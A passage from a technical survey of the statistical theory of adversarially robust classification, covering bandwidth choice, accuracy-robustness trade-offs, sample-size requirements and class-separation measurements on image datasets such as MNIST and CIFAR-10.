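The attack term is already about three times the statistical term. A hundred times as much data would reduce the statistical term to 0.001 and leave the attack term unchanged. The recommended bandwidth is $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, compared with $10{,}000^{-1/3}\approx0.046$ for a classifier that ignores the attacker.

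The benefit of the wider bandwidth depends on the sample size. The next table uses the expressions for blurring, label noise and boundary susceptibility from above, again with constants set to 1.

| Examples | Bandwidth | Ordinary excess | Boundary susceptibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.046 (ordinary) | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 (ordinary) | 0.002 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
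| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |

At 10,000 examples the two bandwidths are about equally good. At a million, the ordinary bandwidth is clearly worse, and worse than it was with less data, because the cells have shrunk while the distance an attacker can move an input has not. The wider bandwidth lowers ordinary accuracy, and the preprint describes this trade-off with a curve.

The sample size at which the two terms are equal tells us when more data stops helping much. In the first regime it is

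$$n=r^{-(2\beta+d)/(\beta+1)}.$$

In the example, this is 1,000 samples. With ten features instead of one, and the same $\beta$, $\alpha$ and $r$, it is $10^{12}$. Lack of data is therefore the main limit in high dimensions, unless the label probability is much smoother or the radius is much larger.

These figures only compare orders of magnitude. They can't replace a sample-size calculation, because the constants are unknown and may be large. The rate also measures excess risk over the Bayes error rate, so once the attack term dominates, it doesn't show how quickly a learned classifier approaches the $r$-optimal one. Suppose the lowest possible adversarial risk is 0.03 above the Bayes error rate, and a rule's adversarial risk settles at 0.06 above it. Both are compatible with an attack term of 0.032 times a constant, but the rule's risk stays 0.03 above the minimum. The rate therefore doesn't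 replace the $r$-consistency theorem for pruned data.

### Weaker attackers and numerical predictions

The attack term would be much smaller if the attacker knew less. In *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2020) studied two attackers who use neither the trained classifier nor the actual label of the example. The first moves each input a distance $r$ in a random direction, and the second moves it to the nearby point where the true $\eta$ most favours the other label. In the notation used here, the rate is the larger of the ordinary rate and $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, and the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule attains it with a suitable $k$.

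Much of the difference arises because the weaker attacker doesn't know the label. At an input where both labels are equally likely, this attacker gains nothing by changing the prediction, since either prediction is wrong half the time, while an attacker who knows the label can make the prediction wrong every time. In the worked example, the term for the weaker attack is $r^{3/2}=0.001$ instead of 0.032.

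Xing and colleagues also tested the intuitive defence of adding the same random noise to the training inputs. They proved that it does not help when $r$ is small. The excess errors with and without the added noise become equal as the sample grows, provided each version uses its best $k$.

Predicting a number is also easier to protect than predicting a label. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found that the smallest worst-case average error under attack is of order

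$$r^{\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

A small change in the input changes the value of a smooth true function only slightly, but it can flip a label. The recommended bandwidth is the larger of $r$ and the ordinary bandwidth, so it stays at 0.046 in the worked example. The attack starts to dominate only at a radius of about 0.046, compared with about 0.002 for labels.

Smoothing still matters for numerical predictions. Without an attacker, some estimators that pass exactly through every noisy training point converge at the best possible rate. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove that under attack every such estimator has extra error, which depends on the largest noise value among the training points within $r$ of an input. More data put more points within that distance, so the extra error can grow with the sample size,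 which they call the "curse of sample size".

With 1,000 training inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and $r=0.01$, about 20 training points lie within $r$ of a typical input. If the noise is Gaussian, the largest of 20 noise values in magnitude is typically about 2.1 standard deviations from zero. With 100,000 training inputs, about 2,000 points lie within $r$, and the largest noise value is typically about 3.6 standard deviations from zero.

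### Choosing the bandwidth from the data

The recommended bandwidth depends on $\beta$, which is unknown in practice, so Zhang and colleagues choose the bandwidth by validation, in a procedure they call ALPHA (adversarial local polynomial classification with holdout aggregation). The user supplies the radius $r$ and the degree of the polynomials.

1. Split the sample at random, and set aside about $n/\ln n$ examples for validation. Out of 10,000 examples, this is about 1,100.
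2. List the candidate bandwidths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, stopping before they fall below $r$. With several features, each has its own bandwidth, and the list contains every combination whose cells would hold about one training example or more on average.
3. Fit the local polynomial classifier on the training part with each candidate.
4. For each fitted classifier, count the validation examples for which some point within $r$ gets the wrong label. Keep the classifier with the lowest count.
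5. Repeat the first four steps on several random splits, and let the selected classifiers decide each label by majority vote.

With one feature and $r=0.01$, there are seven candidates, from 1 to 1/64.

If $\alpha\beta<d$, ALPHA attains the minimax rate without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Selecting among candidates adds an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\ln n\,\ln\ln n}{n}\right)^{(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)},$$

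which eventually shrinks faster than the statistical term. "Eventually" can be a long way off, however. In the worked example, with constants set to 1, the selection error is 0.024 at 10,000 examples, compared with a statistical term of 0.01. It becomes the smaller of the two only at about $5\times10^{11}$ examples.

Step 4 makes the procedure robust. A simulation in the preprint, with 400 examples and the flat label probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac14(2x-1)|2x-1|$, compared this choice of bandwidth with one based on ordinary validation errors. As the radius increased, boundary susceptibility rose sharply under the ordinary choice. It stayed much lower under the adversarial choice, with only a modest increase in ordinary excess error.

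A second simulation had two features, with a label probability that was rough in one and linear in the other. Using a separate bandwidth for each feature gave a noticeably lower adversarial risk than using a shared one at small radii, but the difference nearly disappeared at large radii.

### A test on breast cancer data

Zhang and colleagues also compared ALPHA with four other methods on 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant. They used three measurements of the cell nuclei: mean texture, worst area and worst smoothness. They converted each measurement to a rank between 0 and 1, trained on 80% of the cases and tested on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They trained every method for an attack radius of 0.08 and tested it at 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. The table gives the error averaged over the 17 radii.

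| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| PGD-AT | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| TRADES | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
| AP-kNN | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust 1-NN | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

PGD-AT and TRADES are neural networks with adversarial training. AP-kNN is a nearest-neighbour rule on pruned data, and Robust 1-NN is the modified rule of Wang and colleagues. ALPHA performed about as well as the two neural networks at small radii and better at larger ones. Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors at every radius.

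Each test set has 114 cases, so the 0.0044 lead over PGD-AT is about half a case per split, and the lead over AP-kNN is about three cases. The standard errors measure variation between random splits of the same 569 cases, so they understate the uncertainty about new patients.

The comparison also suits ALPHA in some ways. Three features are few enough for a method that divides the space into cells. With 455 training cases, the candidate list allows at most nine halvings across all features, so with 20 or 30 features most could not be divided at all. Converting the measurements to ranks spreads each one evenly over its range, which brings the data closer to the density assumption. The preprint's authors chose the data set, the features and the competing methods' settings, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test.

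## Working out what robustness costs in accuracy

Robust training can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs for two reasons. First, the $r$-optimal classifier may itself be less accurate than the Bayes classifier. At $r=3$ in the three-point example, it is right only 60% of the time, and more data cannot change that. Second, a learner with limited data can lose further accuracy, because a wide bandwidth leaves an attacker few boundaries to exploit but also smooths over real changes in the label.

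### Two classes of unequal size

For two equally likely Gaussian classes with the same spread, the Bayes classifier is also $r$-optimal as long as the attacker cannot make the classes identical, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues proved that when one class is more common, the $r$-optimal boundary moves with $r$, and no classifier has both the highest accuracy and the highest astuteness.

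Suppose positive inputs have mean 1, negative inputs have mean −1, both have standard deviation 1, and a share $\pi$ of the examples is positive. The classifier answers +1 above a boundary $t$. A formula for linear classifiers in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives its adversarial risk, with $Z$ a standard normal variable:

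$$\pi\,P(Z\le t+r-1)+(1-\pi)\,P(Z\le r-1-t).$$

For $r<1$ this is lowest at

$$t=-\frac{1}{2(1-r)}\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The attack brings the class means $2r$ closer together, so an input's position is less informative and the class sizes matter more. With $\pi=0.8$, the Bayes classifier has its boundary at −0.69 and an accuracy of 88.8%. The table compares the $r$-optimal classifier with the Bayes classifier, in percentage points.

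| Radius | $r$-optimal boundary | Accuracy lost | Astuteness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.77 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

At $r=0.1$ the attack raises the error rate of either classifier by about 1.5 points, and the choice between them hardly matters.

### Why the loss vanishes at small radii

Morris and Murray proved in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) that, for many other distributions too, the region that an $r$-optimal classifier labels +1 converges to the Bayes classifier's region as $r$ shrinks to zero. They measure the gap by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of either region lies from the other, within a bounded part of the space. Their theorem assumes that both classes have continuous, bounded densities and that the Bayes classifier is essentially unique.

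Their bound on the gap was a multiple of $r^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, $r=0.01$ and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.68. They expected the true rate to be $r$. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves this rate for smooth Bayes boundaries. For boundaries with corners, it proves a bound that is a multiple of $\sqrt r$.

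The proof works by relabelling a ball. Suppose an $r$-optimal classifier assigns +1 to a point at distance $D$ outside the Bayes classifier's +1 region. Relabelling a ball of radius $R$ there as −1 reduces ordinary error, because −1 is more likely there by an amount proportional to $D$. It can also create a new boundary around the ball, and an adversary can change the label of inputs within $r$ of that boundary. Relative to the ball's volume, the resulting increase in risk is proportional to $r/R$. If $D$ exceeded some multiple of $r/R$, relabelling would therefore lower the adversarial risk, which is impossible because the $r$-optimal classifier already has the lowest.

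- In general the ball must fit between the point and the Bayes region, so $R$ is about $D/2$. Then $D^2$ is at most a multiple of $r$, and $D$ at most a multiple of $\sqrt r$.
- If the Bayes boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed size can touch the protruding part from outside. $R$ then does not shrink with $D$, and $D$ is at most a multiple of $r$.

A rough calculation by Morris and colleagues suggests that neither rate can improve. Let the Bayes region be a wedge in the plane. Rounding its tip over a distance $s$ shortens the boundary by about $s$, which lowers the adversarial risk by about $rs$. It also mislabels an area of about $s^2$ where one label is more likely by about $s$, which adds about $s^3$ to the risk. The best $s$ is of order $\sqrt r$. For a disc, shrinking the radius by $s$ lowers the risk by about $rs$ but adds about $s^2$, so the best $s$ is of order $r$.

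These distances imply bounds on error rates. If the two boundaries are at most $s$ apart, the classifiers disagree on a share of inputs proportional to $s$, and each disagreement adds at most a multiple of $s$ to the chance of error, so the accuracy lost is at most of order $s^2$. For a smooth Bayes boundary, this bound is of order $r^2$, which fits the Gaussian example, where doubling $r$ from 0.1 to 0.2 made the loss about five times as large. With corners, the same argument gives a loss of order $r$ at most.

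### What the bounds assume

Morris and colleagues need conditions on both the densities and the Bayes boundary:

- The class densities are continuous everywhere, change at a bounded rate near the Bayes boundary, and never both vanish.
- The difference between the two densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary. They call this non-degeneracy.
- The boundary has no cusps and, for the faster rate, no corners. When distance is the largest change in any coordinate, some polygons also count as smooth.

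If the labels are equally likely throughout a region, there are many Bayes classifiers. In that case, Morris and Murray show only that the $r$-optimal region ends up between the smallest and the largest Bayes region. Morris and colleagues cite a sharper result by Bungert and Stinson, who show that the $r$-optimal classifiers approach a Bayes classifier with the smallest boundary length, weighted by the density of the data.

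The boundary can also move farther if the label probability crosses 1/2 too gently. Let inputs lie between −1 and 1 with density $\tfrac12(1+x/2)$, which puts more of them on the right. The Bayes boundary is at 0 for both of the following label probabilities. If $\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x$, the $r$-optimal boundary at $r=0.01$ is at about −0.005. If $\eta(x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x|x|$, which has zero slope at 0, it is at about −0.07. In this second case the distance between the two boundaries is of order $\sqrt r$, even though a boundary on a line has no corners.

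The constants are also unknown. The theorem formally covers every $r$ up to 1, but for larger radii the proof makes the constant so large that the bound exceeds the width of the region under study. The theorem therefore gives no information about the loss at a particular radius.

### Distributions built to create a conflict

The accuracy loss at a given radius can be large and appear suddenly. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three Gaussian classes in a row, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data and each outer class 35%. The Bayes classifier uses all three labels, but the more robust rule never predicts the middle one.

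With means of −2, 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 1, the best classifier keeps all three labels up to a radius of about 0.35 and is right about 79% of the time. Beyond that radius, dropping the middle class gives higher astuteness, and accuracy falls abruptly to 68%. Neighbouring classes overlap heavily in this example. Dobriban and colleagues found no such jumps with two classes.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a sharper conflict between the two, with equally likely labels $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $m$ times the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign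 of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by $2m=0.06$ can turn a mean of $m$ into $-m$. The average of the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the problem affects every classifier, however it was trained. Against this attacker, a classifier with accuracy at least $1-\delta$ has astuteness at most

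$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$, an accuracy of 99% caps astuteness at 19%, and an accuracy of 96% caps it at 76%.

The attacker can imitate the examples in which the strong feature is wrong, which make up 5% of the data. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all examples must get at least four fifths of that 5% right, and it can do so only by relying on the weak features instead of the strong one. For the other 95% of the data, the attacker can reverse the weak features, which produces inputs of the same kind with the opposite label. The classifier gets at least four fifths of these wrong, so its astuteness is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy, and 95% astuteness at any radius below 1.

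The bound covers all classifiers, although Morris and colleagues describe the conflict as one for linear classifiers that a more flexible class might avoid. The conflict arises because the radius is at least twice the signal in each weak feature. At $r=m/10$, the average of the weak features still has an astuteness of 99.7%. The conflict also requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, since with $p=1$ that feature alone would be perfect. The construction relies on the assumption that reversing 10,000 weak signals leaves the true label unchanged, which is for the user to judge in each application.

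### Accuracy budgets for a learner with limited data

Robust training can even raise accuracy when there are few examples. Tsipras and colleagues trained neural networks on image data sets of increasing size. On small samples, especially of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images. As the samples grew, the robust networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. A likely explanation is that protecting against small changes smooths the classifier, which helps while noise is the main source of error.

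Zhang and colleagues quantify how much robustness a learner loses by insisting on accuracy. They consider only learning rules whose expected ordinary excess is at most a budget $b$ on every distribution in their class, and ask how low the worst-case adversarial excess of such a rule can be. Both excesses are again measured over the Bayes error rate. The theorem requires that $b$ be at least a multiple of the ordinary minimax rate, that $\beta\le1$, and that $\alpha\beta<1$, where $\beta$ is the smoothness of the label probability in its roughest direction and $\alpha$ is the margin exponent.

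The answer is the usual statistical term plus an attack term that depends on the budget:

| Budget | Range of $b$ | Attack term |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | up to $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$ | $r^{\alpha\beta}$ |
| Moderate | between the two limits | $r\,b^{-(1-\alpha\beta)/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$ |
| Loose | above $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ | $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ |

The moderate row of the table follows from the last section's estimates. A budget of $b$ allows cells of width $b^{1/(\beta(1+\alpha))}$, and the boundary susceptibility at that width is approximately the expression in that row.

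Once the budget is loose enough to allow the bandwidth that is best against the attacker, increasing it brings no further gain. A tight budget forces the rule to follow the Bayes classifier almost exactly. Inputs within $r$ of the Bayes boundary have a label probability within about $r^\beta$ of 1/2, and the margin condition limits their share to about $r^{\alpha\beta}$, so tightening the budget further does not make the rule any less robust.

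Take one feature, $\beta=1$, $\alpha=1/2$ and $r=n^{-1/2}$. The ordinary minimax rate is also $n^{-1/2}$. Without a budget, the best adversarial excess falls as $n^{-3/8}$. A rule that must also achieve the ordinary rate has $b$ of order $n^{-1/2}$, and its adversarial excess falls only as $n^{-1/3}$. The ratio grows as $n^{1/24}$, which is about 1.8 at a million examples and reaches 10 only at $10^{24}$. For a million examples and $r=0.001$, with all constants set to 1:

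| Accuracy budget | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| 0.002 | 0.0079 |
| 0.004 | 0.0063 |
| 0.0056 or more | 0.0056 |

Giving up a further half a percentage point of accuracy thus roughly halves the damage from attacks.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the three regimes in a simulation with 3,000 examples and radii of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. In their label probability, the more likely label flips on two strips, each about 0.1 wide, around 1/2 and 3/4. For each budget from 0.02 to 0.1, they picked the fitted classifier with the lowest true adversarial excess among those within the budget. As the budget grew, this excess stayed nearly constant at first, fell over a middle range and then levelled off.

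The pattern comes from the strips. Ignoring the strip around 1/2 adds about 0.016 to the error rate, and ignoring the one around 3/4 adds about 0.032. Keeping either strip at $r=0.02$ makes 8% of the inputs fragile, which adds at least 0.04 to the adversarial excess. Ignoring both strips is therefore better against an attacker, but the added error exceeds a small budget. The simulation chose classifiers by their true excess, which is unknown in practice, so it shows the best trade-off available among the fitted classifiers rather than what a learner would achieve.

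### One classifier or two

One classifier can be both accurate and robust if few inputs lie within $r$ of the boundary halfway between the classes. Chowdhury and Urner proved that the $r$-optimal classifier then loses at most that share in accuracy. One classifier can also do both when the classes overlap, provided the label probability crosses 1/2 with a clear slope and the regions are much wider than $r$. In terms of the curve, this is the case $\alpha=\beta=1$, and the ordinary bandwidth, if it is at least $r$, already gives an attack term of order $r$, which is the best possible. For rougher label probabilities, $r$ must be small enough that the sampling error exceeds the attack term. In the worked case with a million examples, that means an $r$ below about 0.0001.

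A learner has to choose between accuracy and robustness if $r$ is comparable to the width of the regions where one label is more likely, or to the strength of the features on which high accuracy depends. The learner can check this by estimating each candidate classifier's error on validation data with and without the attack. If one candidate has nearly the lowest error in both cases, the learner can use it. Otherwise, the learner can find the lowest adversarial error at each of several minimum accuracies, to see how much adversarial error falls for each point of accuracy lost.

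The decision then depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker alters a randomly chosen share $q$ of the inputs. In the Gaussian example with $\pi=0.8$ and $r=0.5$, the $r$-optimal classifier loses 2.5 points of accuracy on unaltered inputs and gains 2.2 on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors than the Bayes classifier only if $q$ is above about 53%. In the three-class example at the same radius, it loses 11 points and gains 5, so $q$ must be above about 68%.

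## Finding out whether data, sample size or learning rule is to blame

A classifier may be less astute at the chosen radius than its user needs. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri list three possible explanations, and each has a different remedy.

- The classes may be too close together. No classifier is then astute, and only a smaller radius or more informative features would help.
- The sample may be too small. A robust classifier exists, and the rule would find it with more examples.
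- The learning rule may converge to the wrong classifier. More examples do not help, and the user needs another rule.

It makes sense to check the data first, then the sample size, then the learning rule. If the classes are too close, the other two explanations don't matter, and a rule's limit matters only if the sample is large enough for the rule to get near it.

### Measuring astuteness

Measuring true astuteness requires an exact attack, like those Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri used on nearest neighbours and histograms. For neural networks, exact computation is NP-hard in general (Prach and Lampert, 2024, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*). Most experiments therefore use a heuristic attack, which may miss an adversarial example and so overstate astuteness.

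A certificate, by contrast, can only underestimate astuteness. Prach and Lampert train 1-Lipschitz networks, whose vector of class scores never moves farther than the input does. Moving an input by a Euclidean distance of $r$ can shrink the lead of one score over another by at most $\sqrt2\,r$. If the correct class leads every other class by more than that, no attack within $r$ succeeds. The share of examples with such a lead is therefore a lower bound on astuteness.

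Suppose a network withstands a heuristic attack on 60% of test examples and has a certificate for 45%. Its true astuteness on the test set is then between 45% and 60%. If the highest possible astuteness is 95%, the network falls short by 35 to 50 points, and the shortfall needs an explanation. If the highest possible astuteness is 62%, the network may be almost optimal or as much as 17 points below the optimum, so its astuteness should be measured more precisely before any diagnosis.

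### How far apart the classes are

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the distances between differently labelled images in four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of ImageNet photographs (Restricted ImageNet). The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with different labels.

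| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

If the smallest distance between training images of different classes is more than twice the attack radius, some classifier labels every training image correctly under any attack within that radius. All four datasets meet this condition. SVHN has the smallest margin, since the allowed perturbations of images from different classes would start to overlap at a radius of 0.047.

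The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images. A single mislabelled duplicate reduces the smallest distance between differently labelled images to zero. The SVHN duplicate lowers the highest possible astuteness by only 1/73,257, so the highest possible astuteness is the better measure.

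*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) computes such ceilings for pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), with 2,000 training images per class. With distance measured by the largest pixel change, the ceiling was almost always 100%. It fell to 50% at a radius of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

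With Euclidean distance, adversarial training stopped converging at a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. It failed at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10 even though that dataset's classes were the farthest apart, and an attacker needed by far the largest radius there to bring the accuracy ceiling down to chance.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023), Dai, Ding and colleagues extended the calculation to all ten classes and the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the ceilings with the best certified models on a public leaderboard, again using Euclidean distance.

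| Dataset | Radius | Ceiling on the training set | Certified accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 100% | 73% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 100% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 100% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 100% | 20% |

With ten classes, the exact ceiling takes too much computation at larger radii, so Dai and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds on it. They got the upper bound by counting only conflicts among two, three or four images. For the lower bound, they used a version of the Caro–Wei theorem, by which a dataset has a conflict-free subset of at least $\sum_i 1/(1+c_i)$ examples, where $c_i$ is the number of examples that conflict with example $i$. If 9,000 examples have no conflicts and 1,000 have one each, there is a conflict-free subset of at least 9,500 examples.

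The two bounds are nearly equal at the radii that researchers usually test. They start to differ at a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 at radius 3, the calculation found 3 million three-way and 10 million four-way conflicts, but none of them changed the upper bound.

### Why a separated sample can mislead

These ceilings describe samples, and a sample can be perfectly separated even if the classes overlap in the distribution it came from. For example, if each of 60,000 images has 784 pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides each label, no classifier can be expected to label more than half of new images correctly.

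Two such images differ by at most $t$ in every pixel with probability $(2t-t^2)^{784}$. There are about 900 million pairs with opposite labels, so the closest pair is typically about 0.84 apart, compared with 0.737 for real digits. At $r=0.4$ the ceiling is 100% for the sample and 50% for the distribution. A fresh test set would not show the problem, because its images would be just as far from the training images.

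In high dimensions, random points are nearly always far apart, so a large distance between sampled images is weak evidence that no images with the opposite label could occur between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the distribution. They argue that close pairs with opposite labels must at least be rare, since none appear in the test sets. But the noise example has no such pairs in its test set either.

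Certified accuracy on fresh images is better evidence, because the distribution's ceiling on robust accuracy is at least as high. Prach and Lampert report a network with 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, so the ceiling at that radius is at least about 62%. They believe it is close to 100%, because people classify such images accurately and changes this small do not affect their judgment. This is a good argument for changes nobody can see, but it weakens as the radius grows.

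### Counting the examples that nearest neighbours need

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is $r$-consistent on separated data, so when it fails there, the sample is too small. The rule needs a training point near almost every input that might occur. If inputs are lists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, dividing the space into cells of side 0.1 gives $10^d$ cells. Under the largest-change distance, two points in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart.

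Prach and Lampert calculate how many examples are enough for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule. They divide the input space into $10^d$ cells and suppose that some classifier has astuteness 1 at radius 0.1. If a training point lies in the same cell as a test input, the rule is then correct and robust at that input at radius 0.05. For a cell with probability $p$, the chance that a test input falls in it and all $n$ training points miss it is $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most about $1/(en)$ for any $p$. Summed over all cells, the chance that a test input has no training point in its cell is at most about $10^d/(en)$, which is 1% when $n$ is about $37\times10^d$.

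| Features | Cells of side 0.1 | Examples that guarantee 99% astuteness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 370 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,700 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 37,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 37 million |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 370 billion |
| 784 | $10^{784}$ | $3.7\times10^{785}$ |

For attackers limited by Euclidean distance, the number may be larger still, of order $c^d d^{d/2}$ for some constant $c$.

The guarantee covers the case where data fall in every cell, but real data may occupy very few. If all the inputs lie on a curve of length 5, we can cut it into 50 pieces of length 0.1, and 1,850 examples are enough whether the curve lies in 2 dimensions or 784.

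A test set shows directly whether a particular sample is dense enough. For each test image, let $s$ be the distance to the nearest training image with a different label, and $t$ the distance to the nearest one with the same label. An attacker with radius $r$ can shorten the first distance and lengthen the second by at most $r$ each, so the 1-nearest-neighbour rule is safe whenever

$$t<s-2r.$$

For the SVHN test image closest to a training image of a different digit, $s$ is 0.110 and $r$ is 0.031, so $t$ must be below 0.048. The training set would therefore need another photograph of the same digit in which no pixel value differs by more than 12 of the 255 brightness levels. On CIFAR-10 the limit is about 40 levels. Few pairs of separate photographs are likely to match that closely, so the sample can be far too small for nearest neighbours even when the classes are well separated.

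### When robustness needs more data than accuracy

A different learning rule can use a sample more efficiently, but robustness can need many more examples than accuracy whatever the rule. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this for two equally likely Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where the learner has to estimate $\mu$ from the sample.

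Bhagoji and colleagues found the lowest possible error for this problem at each sample size. The best rule estimates $\mu$ from the training data and then moves every coordinate of the estimate towards zero by the attack radius $r$. It ignores coordinates smaller than $r$, because an attacker can erase them.

In this example, the data have 10,000 features with a noise standard deviation of 1, the means have coordinates that are typically about 0.1, and an attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The table gives the lowest average error that any learning rule can achieve, first without the attacker and then with it, calculated from the formula of Bhagoji and colleagues.

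| Training examples | Lowest error without an attack | Lowest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.02% |
| unlimited | practically 0 | 0.005% |

With ten examples, a learner can be almost perfectly accurate, but it has no useful defence against adversarial perturbations. The data allow an astuteness of 99.995%, so this failure is due entirely to the sample size.

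For means this small relative to the noise, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning takes between a constant multiple of $r^2d/\log d$ and a constant multiple of $r^2d$ examples. In the example, $r^2d$ is 100. Prach and Lampert state the lower bound with $\sqrt d$ in place of $d$, which is equivalent if their $r$ is measured in units of a typical coordinate of the mean instead of the noise. In those units, $r$ is 1 and $r^2\sqrt d$ is also 100.

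Later work found larger gaps. Prach and Lampert report a result by Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) that, even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, learning one with the largest possible margin can take $d$ times as many examples. Prach and Lampert also construct a case in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with $d$, at radii well below the largest possible.

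In this construction, the first $d-1$ features are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so together they identify a corner of a cube. A fixed table $\varphi$ assigns a label to every corner. The last feature is the label times a tiny number $\delta$.

- A classifier that knows the table is always right, and it is robust at any radius below 1, because rounding the first $d-1$ features undoes the attack.
- A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature is always right without an attack, and needs no training data.
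- An attacker with radius $\delta$ can set the last feature to zero. The learner then has to know the label of the corner, and if the sample doesn't contain that corner, the learner can only guess.

When $d=23$, there are about 4.2 million corners, and a sample of 60,000 examples covers at most 1.4% of them. No learning rule has an average astuteness above 51% over all possible tables. Reaching 99% would take about 16 million examples.

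The problem is so hard because the table of labels is completely arbitrary. Nearby photographs probably have related labels that a good rule could exploit, so the theorem doesn't show that image classification needs exponentially many examples.

### What happens on real images

If high robust accuracy is possible on the training set, we can check whether the classifier achieves it. On CIFAR-10 with radius 0.031, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step gradient attack on about 93% of the training images but only 43.5% of the test images. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but that can't explain a drop of about 50 points. The network fitted the training set, and its robustness generalised poorly to the test set.

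Dai and colleagues found a different failure in a three-class version of CIFAR-10. At a radius where the ceiling on robust accuracy was close to 100%, their robustly trained network correctly classified little more than 40% of the *training* images under attack. More examples are unlikely to fix this, because the network does not fit the ones it has. Robust networks do not seem to lack capacity in general. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes over CIFAR-10 and certified almost every training image at radius 1, although its test performance was much worse.

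To test the effect of sample size, Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 while keeping total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Extra computation alone helped much less. If that pace continued, raising accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take about six doublings, or 64 times the data. It would probably take more, since gains shrink at high accuracy, as they did on MNIST.

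They also looked for the equivalent of the tiny last feature by rewriting each image in terms of 3,072 principal components, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 together account for about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained only on these had about 85% test accuracy. An attacker can erase such small differences with small changes to the image, so robust networks cannot use them and have to learn from larger features, which generalise less well.

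### Whether the rule has the right limit

The last explanation is that the rule would fail even with unlimited data. Theorems or counterexamples settle whether this is true of the non-parametric rules in the earlier sections, and the table summarises them for inputs in ordinary finite-dimensional space. Every "yes" about astuteness is for a radius or region slightly smaller than the target's.
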